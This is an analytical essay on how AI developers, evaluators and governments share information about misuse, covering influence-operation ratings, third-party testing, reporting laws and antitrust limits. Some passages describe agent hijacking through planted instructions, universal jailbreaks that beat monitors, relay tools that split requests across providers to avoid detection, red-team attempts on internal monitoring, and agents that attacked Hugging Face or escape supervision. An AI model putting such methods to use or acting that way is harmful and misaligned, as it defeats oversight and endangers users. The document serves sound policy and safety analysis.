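Ben Nimmo, who later became an investigator at OpenAI, published the Breakout Scale through the Brookings Institution in 2020. A Category One operation stays within one community on one platform. A Category Two operation typically runs on several platforms but has no real audience beyond its own accounts. In Category Three, the operation has reached several communities on several platforms, and in Category Four, mainstream media have picked it up. The top two categories are for operations that celebrities amplify or that lead to violence or a change in policy.

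Anthropic rated eight of the nine operations it reported. It put one in Category One, three in Category Two and three in Category Three. The radio operation in the Central African Republic reached Category Four because a station broadcast its content daily. OpenAI's recent ratings run from Category One to the low end of Category Four.

The two companies don't seem to apply the scale the same way. Anthropic put the Bangladeshi operation in Category Three, although it found no evidence of an audience beyond the channels that carried the videos. OpenAI's *Operation “Stop News”* (2025) put a Russian operation in Category Two, although one of its YouTube channels had about 255,000 views. OpenAI had first put Stop News in Category Three, partly because British websites seemed to have agreed to carry its material. It lowered the rating after the French government agency VIGINUM and other researchers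 found that the operators had probably exploited flaws in those sites to post the material without permission.

Microsoft's count is even harder to compare. Zhou (2025), in *Microsoft*, reports that the company identified more than 200 instances of AI-made content from hostile states in July 2025, over four times as many as in July 2024. The count doesn't measure how many people saw the content, and part of the increase may come from better detection. The network described by the French agency alone published at least 8,913 articles, so such counts depend heavily on what the counters see and what they treat as one instance.

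The evidence so far suggests that distribution matters more than the quality of the writing. Of the six Russian tweets that OpenAI traced to one batch, the most popular had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers. A user linked to Chinese law enforcement reported that one unit had made over 50,000 posts on Western platforms, of which fewer than 150 (0.3%) got more than 300 shares or comments.

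This gives some support to OpenAI's decision to drop persuasion, at least for current models, since the quality of their text has rarely held propagandists back. But audience size is a poor measure of harm to particular people. People working for an exiled Iranian opposition group had an AI agent impersonate a real activist on Telegram and talk to his contacts in Iran. They also sorted people in Iran by details such as their arrest history. Anthropic rated the operation Category Two, although it could have put those people in danger.

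### Operations that used several companies' models

Three cases show how information about the same operation can reach different companies.

| Operation | What the companies could see | How the information passed |
|---|---|---|
| A2Z | OpenAI saw the actor's work in 2024, and Anthropic saw later work with Claude | Anthropic's public report |
| Kenyan political posts | OpenAI saw an actor return to its service, and Anthropic saw requests for batches of 50 tweets | A private tip from OpenAI |
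| No Bell | Meta saw Facebook pages, OpenAI saw articles being written, and Google could have seen images being made | A private lead from Meta to OpenAI |

Security Boulevard's *Anthropic Outlines How Bad Actors Abuse Its Claude AI Models* (2025) reports that the A2Z actor was already selling influence to clients when Anthropic found it. Candid.Technology reports that the network ran at least four campaigns and that its fake accounts had instructions to joke when someone called them bots. OpenAI made the connection from Anthropic's published report and didn't mention any private exchange.

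In a case involving Kenya, OpenAI privately told Anthropic about an actor who had returned to its service. Anthropic then found an account producing posts that praised the energy minister for stopping an electricity price rise. Other posts claimed that the opposition was falling apart ahead of the 2027 election. Anthropic removed the account and rated the operation Category One.

Neither company's framework has a threshold for this threat, and the Frontier Model Forum's agreement mostly leaves propaganda out. The two rivals still cooperated against a campaign that reached almost nobody. But this is only one tip, and outsiders can't tell how often such cooperation happens because both companies usually say only that they shared information with "partners".

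No Bell involved OpenAI, Meta and Google. Its operator used ChatGPT to write articles about African politics, many of them signed by a "Dr Manuel Godsin" who doesn't seem to exist. Meta could see that some people managing the Facebook pages were in Russia, while OpenAI could see Russian instructions that the operator said came from a manager. The operator also asked ChatGPT for image prompts to use with Google's Gemini. OpenAI published this detail but didn't say whether it had told Google privately.

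Sometimes a developer that finds an influence operation doesn't know which other company to tell. The Stop News operators had ChatGPT break a script into two-sentence pieces and write a video prompt for each. OpenAI could read the prompts, and it found the finished videos on TikTok, but it couldn't identify the company whose tool had made them. That company might have seen only harmless-looking requests for footage.

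Hackers have made switching even easier. Google Threat Intelligence Group describes a Chinese-linked group that used relay software to pool Gemini, Claude and OpenAI accounts, so each company would see only part of its work. Help Net Security's *Threat actors are giving AI agents a bigger role in cyberattacks* (2026) describes another group that used a switching tool to send requests to Claude, Gemini or OpenAI's coding tool, Codex. Google recommends watching for the network traffic that such relay software produces, and this monitoring would work equally well against propagandists.

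### Why companies share more about child sexual abuse material

Technology companies have shared information about child sexual abuse material for much longer and on a much larger scale. American law makes it a crime to possess this material and requires online services to report any they find to the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children, but doesn't require them to search for it.

Companies can't simply send each other the images, so they share hashes, which are short codes computed from a file. Some hashes, such as Microsoft's PhotoDNA, barely change when somebody resizes or slightly edits a picture. A service can compare the hash of each upload with a list of hashes of known abuse images without anyone having to look at the originals again.

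Lantern, a programme that the industry group Tech Coalition launched in November 2023, also lets companies share signals about suspicious accounts, such as usernames, email addresses and web links. During its trial, the file-hosting company Mega contributed links that helped Meta remove more than 10,000 Facebook and Instagram profiles, pages and accounts. Companies don't treat a signal as proof, so each one investigates for itself and applies its own rules.

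This works partly because the law defines the material and almost everyone agrees that it is terrible. A company doesn't lose honest customers by blocking a known image. AI makes the job harder because a newly generated image isn't on any list. Developers therefore also need classifiers, which make mistakes. In 2021 a Google classifier flagged photographs that a father had taken of his sick toddler for a doctor. The police cleared him, but Google didn't restore his account.

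The deception in propaganda is mostly about who is posting, so Lantern's account signals are a better model than its hashes. A post that praises Kenya's energy minister is legal and may be sincere, so a hash-style list of forbidden sentences would also catch real supporters. Developers could share the names of fake sites and accounts and let each recipient decide what to investigate, which would suit companies that rank the threat differently.

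Governments' critics also use anonymous accounts, sometimes for their own safety. If one company mistook a group of dissidents for an influence operation, a shared list could get them banned from several services at once.

### Whether publishing is enough

Public reports reach every developer, including those outside any private arrangement, but propagandists can read them too. According to VIGINUM, Stop News used far fewer AI-generated images after Meta and OpenAI exposed it in 2024, and relied more on text and video. Public discussion has had similar effects. Scammers and propagandists asked ChatGPT to leave out long dashes after people began treating them as a sign of AI writing. One No Bell article appeared on a Ghanaian news site with its dashes removed and its sentences garbled.

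These changes aren't entirely bad for defenders, since operators are worse off when they give up a useful tool or publish garbled text. Delay may be a bigger problem, because a private tip can arrive the same day but a public report can take months. OpenAI's regular reports come out about every four months, so a finding made at a random time would wait two months on average. The suspicious articles from the French agency's network appeared in September 2025, and Anthropic described them publicly a year later.

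A company can publish some of its findings and still share the rest. Anthropic published a sample of the French agency's fake sites and made the full list of sites and accounts available separately. Publishing also lets outsiders correct a company's assessment, as when outside research led OpenAI to lower its rating of Stop News.

Sharing information privately works best when a company knows whom to warn, as OpenAI apparently did with the Kenyan operator. Anthropic, by contrast, had no obvious reason to suspect that the people behind its influence-for-hire case had caused problems for OpenAI before.

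## Testing and reporting through third parties

A company that doesn't know which rival to warn about a misuser could tell a third party that works with all of them. The same third party could test everyone's models, so rivals wouldn't have to open their systems to each other. Government institutes and nonprofit evaluators already do a lot of testing, but so far they have done more to check individual companies than to pass warnings between them.

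### What an outsider can do that a rival can't

If six developers wanted to test each other's models in pairs, as OpenAI and Anthropic did in 2025, they would need 15 agreements. With one outside tester, they would need six. The tester also has no chatbot of its own to sell, so a developer risks less by showing it a weakness.

The developer still has to trust the tester with its secrets. METR's *How we protect confidential information* (2026) describes how the nonprofit evaluator protects them. METR gives each unreleased model an animal codename, such as "playful-panda", and only the researchers evaluating that model can see its answers. They use the codename even when both people in a conversation know whose model it is. Staff also avoid confirming that METR lacks access to something, because a few such answers could reveal what it does have access to.

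An organisation that holds several companies' secrets is an attractive target. METR's *Updates* mentions two security incidents in 2026, in which attackers stole a key to some public models and later probed METR's systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive.

An outsider can also put the same questions to every company's model. Epoch AI's *Do the biorisk evaluations of AI labs actually measure the risk* found that, among developers' biology tests, only automatically graded question sets allow easy comparisons between companies. These made up about 40% of Anthropic's biology tests, 50% of OpenAI's and 80% of Google DeepMind's. One of the most common sets came from SecureBio, which serves all three companies. Comparisons also require companies to describe their tests in similar detail. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposed a reporting standard for this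 purpose.

Outsiders could be especially useful for threats that no company ranks first. In the earlier example, two developers each valued a fraud suite at 6 but built suites for biology and hacking instead. If an outsider built the fraud suite and it kept 70% of its value, each developer would gain 4.2 without giving up its own suite. Six such developers would gain 25.2 in total, compared with the 6 that one developer would gain by building it alone.

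That only works if the outsider chooses what to test. The Frontier Model Forum distinguishes confirmatory assessments, which check whether a developer ran its own tests properly, from assessments that use independent methods. A confirmatory assessment is unlikely to turn up a threat that the developer never tested for. Even assessors who use independent methods may follow the developer's priorities. According to OpenAI's *Strengthening safety with external testing*, outside teams tested GPT-5 for autonomy, deception, laboratory planning and hacking. OpenAI's examples don't include fraud or propaganda.

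An outsider can warn every developer about a weakness without revealing whose model had it, though this works badly in small groups. If a tester serves two companies and reports a jailbreak "at one developer", the company that didn't have the problem knows that its rival did. If the tester served six companies, that company couldn't tell which of the other five had the problem.

METR came close to this kind of joint report in early 2026, when four rivals, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI, accepted it as their assessor in a single exercise. The exercise concerned AI agents that act against their developers' wishes, not misuse. In its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, METR wrote that, apart from exceptions it noted, the companies' redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions.

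If strict confidentiality rules mean that only the researchers assigned to playful-panda know about its flaw, their colleagues can't check whether another company's model has the same one. Companies give METR access because of these rules, but the rules also make it harder for METR to pass on what it learns.

### The British and American institutes

The UK AI Security Institute and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) are government bodies that test advanced models. They depend on voluntary agreements with developers. OpenAI and Anthropic each signed one with CAISI's predecessor in August 2024. CAISI tests OpenAI's models for hacking and for chemical and biological dangers, according to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025).

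In July 2025 CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT agent. At first the flaws seemed useless to an attacker because of OpenAI's other protections. CAISI then combined them with agent hijacking, in which an attacker plants instructions in material that an AI agent reads. The combined attack worked about half the time. It could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using and impersonate the user on websites where they had logged in. OpenAI fixed the flaws within one business day.

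CAISI received early access to ChatGPT agent, which helped it understand how the system worked. OpenAI seems very unlikely to give Anthropic the same access shortly before a launch, and the two companies' 2025 exercise covered only public models.

The British institute began testing OpenAI's safeguards against biological misuse in May 2025. OpenAI let the institute's staff use unreleased versions of the safeguards and models with some of the usual refusals removed. The staff could also read the reasoning of the models that monitor conversations, and have some protections switched off to test the others separately. OpenAI fixed the problems they found, and they tested again. The two teams met about once a week.

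The institute sent OpenAI more than a dozen detailed reports. Some described universal jailbreaks, and others described faulty settings that let harmful material through unchecked. By the end of testing, finding a universal jailbreak took sophisticated techniques and set off many warnings. OpenAI would therefore probably have banned a real attacker before they succeeded, though a more patient attacker might spread the work over many accounts.

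Anthropic also works with both institutes, so institute staff could test Claude with the methods that defeated OpenAI's monitors. Outsiders can't tell how often they do this. OpenAI describes only its own exchanges with each institute. In its public account, OpenAI told other developers that a hijacked agent can make a seemingly harmless software flaw dangerous, but it published the account about two months after the tests and left out the details they would need to repeat the attack.

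The institutes can also test downloadable models without the developer's agreement. In *Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models* (2025), CAISI reported that one DeepSeek model complied with 94% of openly malicious requests under a common jailbreak, compared with 8% for the American models it tested. This finding helps other developers understand where a misuser might go after their own models refuse, but it doesn't make the DeepSeek model safer.

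### METR's access at Anthropic

Testing a finished product reveals little about what happens inside a company, so evaluators have asked for deeper access. In March 2026, METR published the results of a three-week attempt to defeat some of Anthropic's internal monitoring. In October, it did the same for OpenAI's monitoring, with help from the nonprofit Redwood Research. Both attempts revealed new weaknesses. METR could use methods from the first test in the second even if it didn't tell OpenAI what it had found at Anthropic.

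Anthropic announced on October 15, 2026, in *An update on independent evaluators*, that it had begun giving a METR team employee-like access. Reuters reported in *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* that six METR employees have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't see customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

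METR can publish its conclusions about Anthropic's risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic can't veto them. Anthropic can require redactions in narrow categories, but METR can dispute these publicly as long as it doesn't reveal what was redacted. This was a concession, because Reuters had reported days earlier that both Anthropic and OpenAI wanted significant control over what reviewers published.

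Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* explains that Anthropic withholds the architecture because it fears leaks from evaluators, who may also work for other companies. Even METR researchers who work with Anthropic on other projects can't see the embedded team's work. These restrictions are a sensible way to protect trade secrets, but they mean that a rival will probably learn of a shared weakness only when METR publishes it.

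METR also can't do much about misusers who switch companies. Its team has no customer data, so it can't see who is misusing Claude or recognise the same person on ChatGPT.

SecureBio, the outside evaluator at Anthropic whose work most directly concerns misuse, has much weaker rights. It is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report. SecureBio is in the lowest of three tiers, where evaluators study narrow questions and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Evaluators in the middle tier get more information and can publish without approval, subject to redactions. Anthropic said it would consider giving SecureBio more access after the review.

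Anthropic compares the METR team to the examiners regulators place inside large banks, but acknowledges that the analogy is imperfect. Bank examiners work for an authority that oversees many banks and can order changes, while METR can only publish its findings and hope that Anthropic or its rivals act on them.

### OpenAI's four assessors

A month later, OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named four organisations that would work inside the company.

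| Assessor | Subject | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Whether models secretly work against their developer, and whether anyone would notice | Six staff for four months, with two public reports |
| METR | Misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
| Transluce | Quality and coverage of OpenAI's tests of model behaviour | Six weeks from early December, with a public report |
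| Goodfire | What happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's researchers, with some findings published |

Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announced a pilot with OpenAI. OpenAI can ask Apollo to redact confidential information, but it can't ask Apollo to redact a finding simply because it is unfavourable. Apollo can't publish what OpenAI employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo can establish it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can say so and explain how this limits its conclusions.

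Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* says Transluce has similar rights to describe what OpenAI withheld. Transluce can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, although it will have access to at least one of them. It will give its complete findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee can press OpenAI to fix a problem, but it has no obvious reason to tell Google or Anthropic.

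The four assessments concern models that deceive, cheat or escape supervision, and none is mainly about misuse. That focus is understandable a few months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. A better monitor for disobedient agents might also catch one that a criminal is using, but no assessor will be looking for fraudsters or testing how much a model helps a novice with biology.

*OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the principles OpenAI had described in September included time to fix problems before assessors publish them. This delay protects OpenAI's users, but another developer with the same flaw would need a private warning during that time, because the public report would come only afterward.

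### What companies must report to governments

A government can order a company to report an incident, which a nonprofit can't do. But under the law, these reports usually go only from the company to the government. The Frontier Model Forum told a government workshop in May 2026 that it takes no part in mandatory incident reporting. So a company that files a report with a state still has to decide whether to warn its rivals.

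Since January 2026, California's frontier AI law, SB 53, has required developers to report critical safety incidents to the state's Office of Emergency Services within 15 days, or to alert the authorities within 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger. For misuse, developers generally have to report only after serious harm has occurred. Anthropic wouldn't normally have to report a jailbreak that got Claude to explain how to grow a pathogen if nobody had been hurt. Most fraud wouldn't count either. A scheme that took $10,000 from each of 50,000 people would cause $500 million in losses, half the law's threshold for catastrophic financial damage.

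The reports are exempt from California's public records law. From 2027 the office must publish an annual summary that combines the incidents and omits the companies' names. An outsider is well placed to write this kind of report on patterns, but an incident in February might not appear in it for most of a year, and by then a misuser could have tried the same method on every other model.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue will have 72 hours to report critical safety incidents and can face a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). New York officials may therefore learn of an incident 12 days before California officials do. Faster reporting to a state doesn't by itself mean other developers are warned sooner, though officials could pass a warning on.

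The Frontier Model Forum warned that short deadlines can produce unreliable reports if officials expect companies to explain the cause fully. It also worried that broad definitions would make serious incidents hard to find among trivial ones. Both problems seem manageable. A company could send a brief notice within 72 hours and a fuller account later, much as the proposed SAFE exchange would allow.

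The federal government proposed something closer to an exchange in its July 2025 AI Action Plan. The Department of Homeland Security would set up an AI Information Sharing and Analysis Center, working with CAISI and the National Cyber Director. Banks and power companies already have similar centres, where members share warnings about hackers. The new centre would share information about AI-related threats among operators of critical infrastructure. A developer's warning might therefore reach an electricity company but not another developer, unless developers also joined. The plan gave no opening date, and it is unclear how much of the centre exists.

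### The White House accord and the Paris Call

In September 2026 Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed a White House agreement that provides for independent evaluations, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. The agreement is called the White House Accord on Super Intelligence; "super intelligence" is the administration's term for AI in general. The companies are supposed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by December 31, according to Reuters' *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026). Minimum standards for internal controls are due by January 31, 2027.

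The accord may change little at Anthropic and OpenAI, which already had outside evaluators. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presented its four assessments as support for its commitments under the accord. The December deadline could matter more for signatories with less outside scrutiny. But these deadlines concern each company's own controls, so they don't ensure that one company's audit will help another. The audits might still help other companies indirectly, if whoever writes the January standards learns from them.

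The Paris Call for AI Safety and Security comes closer to an exchange because its signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents. Six countries and ten companies signed it on November 9, including France, Canada, OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not, according to The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026). Google and Meta could still receive a warning through the Frontier Model Forum, but Chinese developers have no such alternative.

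The signatories also promised outside testing "where appropriate", but set no deadlines or common limits on risk. A company can decide that testing isn't appropriate, or that an incident isn't serious, without clearly breaking its promise. SB 53, by contrast, sets a firm deadline but doesn't require a timely warning to other developers.

### Who chooses the testers and the threats

Companies can deny evaluators access, so an evaluator whose work depends on access has a reason to avoid offending the company that grants it, even if the company doesn't pay it. Transluce accepts no payment from OpenAI, but OpenAI approves the staff Transluce sends and decides on its requests for more access. Goodfire's position is more awkward because OpenAI considered buying it for over $5 billion, according to a report in The Information that Mowshowitz discusses in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*,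 although Goodfire turned OpenAI down.

Evaluators have criticized companies despite this pressure. METR announced that it had found weaknesses in both companies' monitoring and was still invited to do further work. The right to describe what a company withheld also helps, because evaluators can then publish the refusal as evidence. But readers can't see the criticisms an evaluator decided not to make.

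Critics have pointed out that the assessments are narrow. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, had promised "employee-like access" in September. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, noted that no assessor can read OpenAI's internal Slack messages and that only two seem able to talk to employees, according to Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work, that assessors can ask to speak to more people, and that it expects to deepen its relationships with them.

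Mowshowitz welcomed the assessments but noted that none checks whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. He also mentioned that OpenAI had recently fired three safety researchers, ostensibly for sharing information improperly during an outside collaboration. Justified or not, the firings could make other employees more careful about what they tell an assessor.

Even with more access, investigators would still need enough time and skilled people to analyze what they find. The researchers who investigated the Hugging Face attack had six days at OpenAI and so much material that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents. One of them said the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or missing key details, according to *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026) in Mother Jones, whose publisher has sued OpenAI. A larger team with more time would probably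 do better, but few people have the necessary skills, and the companies compete to hire them.

Government testers are harder for a company to influence, but they have their own threat rankings. When Britain renamed its AI institute in February 2025, ministers said it would focus on risks such as weapons, cyberattacks, fraud and child sexual abuse, and not on bias or freedom of speech. Laws also affect which threats get priority, as the list of risks in OpenAI's governance framework shows.

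If every company worked from the same official list, they would duplicate each other's work, like the two developers in the earlier example who both put biology first. A government may also overlook threats it finds convenient, such as propaganda that serves its own policies.

Government priorities do less harm if they add to companies' own work instead of replacing it. Britain's attention to fraud is useful because Anthropic, Google and OpenAI set no threshold for it in their safety frameworks. If an institute tests whether AI models can help people commit fraud, those companies can keep working on the threats they consider worse.

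## What competition law lets rivals agree on

An outside tester can find weaknesses at several companies without the companies dealing with each other directly. Their lawyers may prefer this, because competition law (antitrust law in the US) forbids competitors to act together in ways that harm their customers. Lawmakers had cartels in mind, such as groups of companies that agreed to raise prices, but two competing AI developers that agree to hold back a dangerous ability have also agreed to offer customers less.

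The main American rule is Section 1 of the Sherman Act, which bans agreements "in restraint of trade". Courts treat some agreements between competitors as illegal *per se*, which means good motives and good results are no defence. Agreements to fix prices, restrict output or divide a market usually fall into this group. Courts judge most other agreements under the "rule of reason", weighing the harm to competition against the benefits.

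Public safety doesn't clearly count as one of those benefits. In 1978 the Supreme Court ruled against an engineering society that had banned competitive bidding, although the society argued that price competition would lead to unsafe work. In the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *AI & Antitrust* (2026), a survey of antitrust experts, one contributor cites this case as a reason to doubt that enforcers may accept less competition in return for more safety. AI companies would probably do better to argue that an agreement improves their products, for example by making a model harder to hijack.

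The Justice Department and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) enforce these rules. State attorneys general can also sue, as can businesses and individuals, who bring most antitrust cases and can normally recover three times their losses. Section 1 applies only to agreements, so a company can't violate it alone. If Anthropic and OpenAI each decide independently to delay a model, they have made no agreement.

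### Which kinds of cooperation are risky

Felstead analysed four antitrust concerns about cooperation on AI safety: output restriction, price fixing, market allocation and the exchange of sensitive information.

Agreeing to restrict output probably carries the most serious antitrust risk. If two developers agreed that neither would release a model with strong hacking skills until both had better classifiers, customers would wait longer for a product they want, and a court might find the agreement illegal *per se*. When Anthropic raised the possibility of a coordinated and verified pause in development, Felstead (2026) warned in *Can Frontier AI Labs Lawfully Agree to Pause?* that antitrust law might prevent it.

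The legal risk of a pause depends on how the companies arrange it. Felstead sees little risk if each developer pauses on its own, none if a law requires the pause, and considerable risk if they sign a contract to pause. A shared auditor might reduce that risk. Each developer would promise the auditor to pause whenever any developer's model failed a test for dangerous abilities. One company's failure would still hold back another's product, but an independent auditor with objective tests would give the companies an argument for judging the arrangement under the rule of reason.

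Two developers might want to agree on a minimum price for their safest models, so that neither has to cut its safety budget to match the other's prices. That would be price fixing, which is illegal even if they spend all the extra revenue on testing. Market allocation means dividing up customers or products, for example when one developer agrees to sell only to businesses and the other only to consumers.

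Sensitive information is more likely to come up in everyday work against misuse. Sharing a jailbreak reveals little about the sender's business because it is a technical finding. But a warning about an unreleased model can reveal when the model will come out and what it can do, which helps a competitor plan its own prices and launches.

Felstead thinks developers are unlikely to raise serious competition concerns by testing each other's models or sharing incident reports, and that courts would probably uphold most cooperation of this kind. This reasoning suggests a rough ranking of forms of cooperation against misuse by legal risk.

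| Form of cooperation | Legal risk | What would increase it |
|---|---|---|
| Exchanging jailbreaks and signs of misuse | Low | Adding prices, customer data or launch dates |
| Testing each other's models | Low | Learning about a competitor's future products |
| Adopting common safeguards | Medium | Setting terms that smaller developers can't meet |
| Agreeing to delay or withhold a model | High | Making the delay binding and open-ended |

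Common safeguards are the hardest agreements to classify under competition law. Suppose two developers agree to answer SecureBio's 149 dual-use biology questions only for verified researchers. The agreement is meant to stop a misuser refused by one developer from getting an answer from the other. But it also stops an honest student without credentials from turning to the other developer, and competition law is supposed to protect that choice.

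The developers could reduce their legal risk by working through a standards organisation, because courts judge the development of standards under the rule of reason. Letting each developer decide whether to adopt the standard would also help, though the developer with the weakest safeguards may then decide not to.

### When one rival tests biology and the other tests hacking

In the earlier example, developer A builds a biology test suite, developer B builds a hacking suite, and they swap. Although they are competitors dividing up work, this would normally look like joint research, because they divide only the testing. Both still sell to the same customers, and each sets its own prices and decides for itself what to do about the results.

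The US law now called the National Cooperative Research and Production Act has covered joint research since 1984 and joint production since 1993. Courts must apply the rule of reason to the joint research and testing it covers. Companies that notify the government of their project can also limit damages to a plaintiff's actual losses instead of triple that amount. Felstead expects the Act to cover tests for misuse that developers design together. But it applies to projects under a contract and excludes agreements that allocate a market between competitors.

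A and B would come close to that exclusion if they divided products as well as tests. Both Anthropic and OpenAI sell models to people who defend software, and OpenAI also has a specialised biology model. If A agreed to leave security customers to B, and B agreed to leave biology to A, calling the deal a safety measure wouldn't make it legal.

Felstead warns that even informal specialisation may look suspicious if it makes companies compete less. People who build a hacking test suite learn what security customers need, so after a few years without such people, A might no longer have a competitive security product. A and B could guard against this by limiting their agreement to the test suites, setting an end date, and leaving each free to build a suite in the other's field.

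Developers that rank threats differently may face less antitrust risk when they cooperate, although no court seems to have ruled on such a case. If A and B rank different threats first, neither has to promise to stay out of any field of research, but if both rank biology first, one may have to pay the other to give up its preferred work. A court would probably be more suspicious of that payment than of two companies trading finished tests.

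### Whether the law really deters cooperation

AI companies have said for years that they don't know what the law allows. In 2024 Anthropic asked American regulators for guidance on how AI companies may coordinate on safety. That December, the Justice Department and the FTC withdrew their general guidelines on collaboration between competitors, issued in 2000, without replacing them.

The best evidence that the law discourages cooperation is the April 2026 Bloomberg article carried by Hindustan Times. Its sources said uncertainty about antitrust guidance was limiting what companies shared about distillation, even though copying was costing them money. The Frontier Model Forum also lists legal ambiguity among the obstacles to sharing.

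However, Bloomberg's sources also said that clearer rules would benefit the companies, so they may have had a reason to make the problem sound serious. The old guidelines wouldn't have helped much. They presumed that certain collaborations were lawful, mainly when the partners had no more than 20% of the market or when at least three other independent research efforts could substitute for theirs. Felstead doubts that these limits would have helped the leading AI developers. After the guidelines were gone, the Forum's members still signed their agreement, and OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models.

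Even a small chance of a lawsuit can stop a worthwhile exchange. In the earlier example, each developer gained 0.9 from a completed swap after accounting for the downside of helping a competitor. If each expects a 2% chance of paying 50 in damages, the expected damages are 1, which exceeds the gain, so neither will swap. If the joint research law cuts those damages to a third, the expected damages fall to about 0.33 and the swap is worthwhile again.

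The argument over whether companies need more protection intensified in September 2026, when Amodei called for a slower pace of AI development and asked the government for a "narrow waiver for certain kinds of safety conversations". The FTC's chairman, Andrew Ferguson, replied that people should be "deeply suspicious" of companies that want both new regulations and an antitrust exemption, according to The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*. He thought the regulations would protect the companies from new competitors. Cohere's co-founder, Aidan Gomez, also objected to letting a few large companies write the rules while protected by a waiver. Hanley and Rao (2026) called the request a ruse in *How to Govern the Pacing of the AI Frontier*.

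OpenAI's Lehane saw no need for an antitrust waiver to discuss safety with Anthropic and Google, and Altman said the company needn't wait for one. Jonathan Kanter, former head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said the law doesn't prohibit legitimate work on safety and security, according to Mondaq's *AI Safety Collaboration And Antitrust*. In *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate*, the lawyer Evan Miller similarly argues that companies have more room to cooperate than the debate suggests.

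The division's current head, Stanley Woodward, offered to meet any leading AI developer that had a concern, but said on September 17 that none had asked, according to Perfil's *EE.UU. evalúa actualizar reglas antimonopolio ante los nuevos riesgos de la IA*. A company that was not sharing jailbreaks with rivals for fear of prosecution could have asked for such a meeting long before. By October, AI companies had instead asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow development together, according to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*.

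The fear is more reasonable when it concerns development speed. On September 18, four people who pay for ChatGPT, Claude, Grok or Gemini sued OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and SpaceXAI, the maker of Grok. They allege that the companies illegally agreed to slow AI development and that this would make subscriptions less valuable (Huamani, 2026, *Lawsuit says Anthropic, OpenAI, SpaceXAI and Google made illegal agreement on AI*). The complaint relies on the companies' public statements, according to *The AI slowdown pact is now a Sherman Act lawsuit* (Stan, 2026).

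The plaintiffs may have trouble proving that executives who publicly supported an essay had made an agreement. But defending such a case is expensive, and reassurance from officials doesn't stop private plaintiffs from suing. Slowing development is also much closer to restricting output than sharing a jailbreak is. The companies' fear of being sued seems justified for agreed delays but exaggerated for technical warnings about misuse. Even an exaggerated fear can keep a company from sharing warnings, because its lawyers will be blamed if it is sued but seldom if it withholds a warning.

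### The objection to Project Glasswing

Cooperation can also raise antitrust concerns by leaving some parties out. Anthropic's Project Glasswing gives selected defenders early access to a model that finds flaws. Singh argued in ProMarket, a University of Chicago publication on competition policy, that the project might violate Section 1.

Singh pointed out that Google could use the model to secure its browser while smaller competitors couldn't. The security company CrowdStrike had access that many smaller security companies lacked. A court might see this as a joint refusal to deal with outsiders, which can be illegal *per se*. Singh also worried that members would start to behave alike as they exchanged best practices, and noted that AI companies have overstated dangers before. OpenAI once held back GPT-2 as possibly too dangerous, but the large-scale harms it had warned about didn't follow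 the model's release.

The refusal-to-deal claim would require Glasswing's members to have agreed on whom to exclude, but Anthropic seems to have chosen the members itself, and a company can generally choose its own customers. Their early rule against sharing findings outside the programme is easier to challenge, because the partners had wanted it and it kept useful information from their competitors. But Anthropic relaxed that rule in May and admitted about 150 more organisations in June. Excluded defenders can also apply to OpenAI's programme.

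Singh proposed that the Justice Department review the project. Officials could examine what members share, how long their exclusive access lasts, and whether they use the model to improve commercial products as well as to repair flaws. A review seems more sensible than requiring Anthropic to admit everyone, since each extra member increases the chance that an attacker will get access.

### Safe harbours and other remedies

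Companies can already ask the Justice Department to review a planned collaboration. The department replies that it doesn't currently intend to sue, that it will sue, or that it won't say. A favourable reply makes a federal government lawsuit much less likely, but it doesn't bind the department later, and private plaintiffs can still sue. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the department used this procedure to clear several joint efforts to supply protective equipment and medicine. Felstead suggests that AI companies may have avoided the procedure because a refusal to answer would leave them more uncertain than before.

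General guidance would help companies that don't want to submit each plan for review. The Justice Department and the FTC opened an inquiry into new collaboration guidelines in February 2026, and comments closed in May. aicentral's *The "Safety" Cartel* reports that the agencies hadn't issued any guidelines by July. In April, Omeed Assefi, then acting head of the Justice Department's antitrust division, said he was open to "creative solutions" but would keep watching for unlawful collaboration, according to Semafor's *DOJ antitrust chief wants US to be AI giant* (2026).

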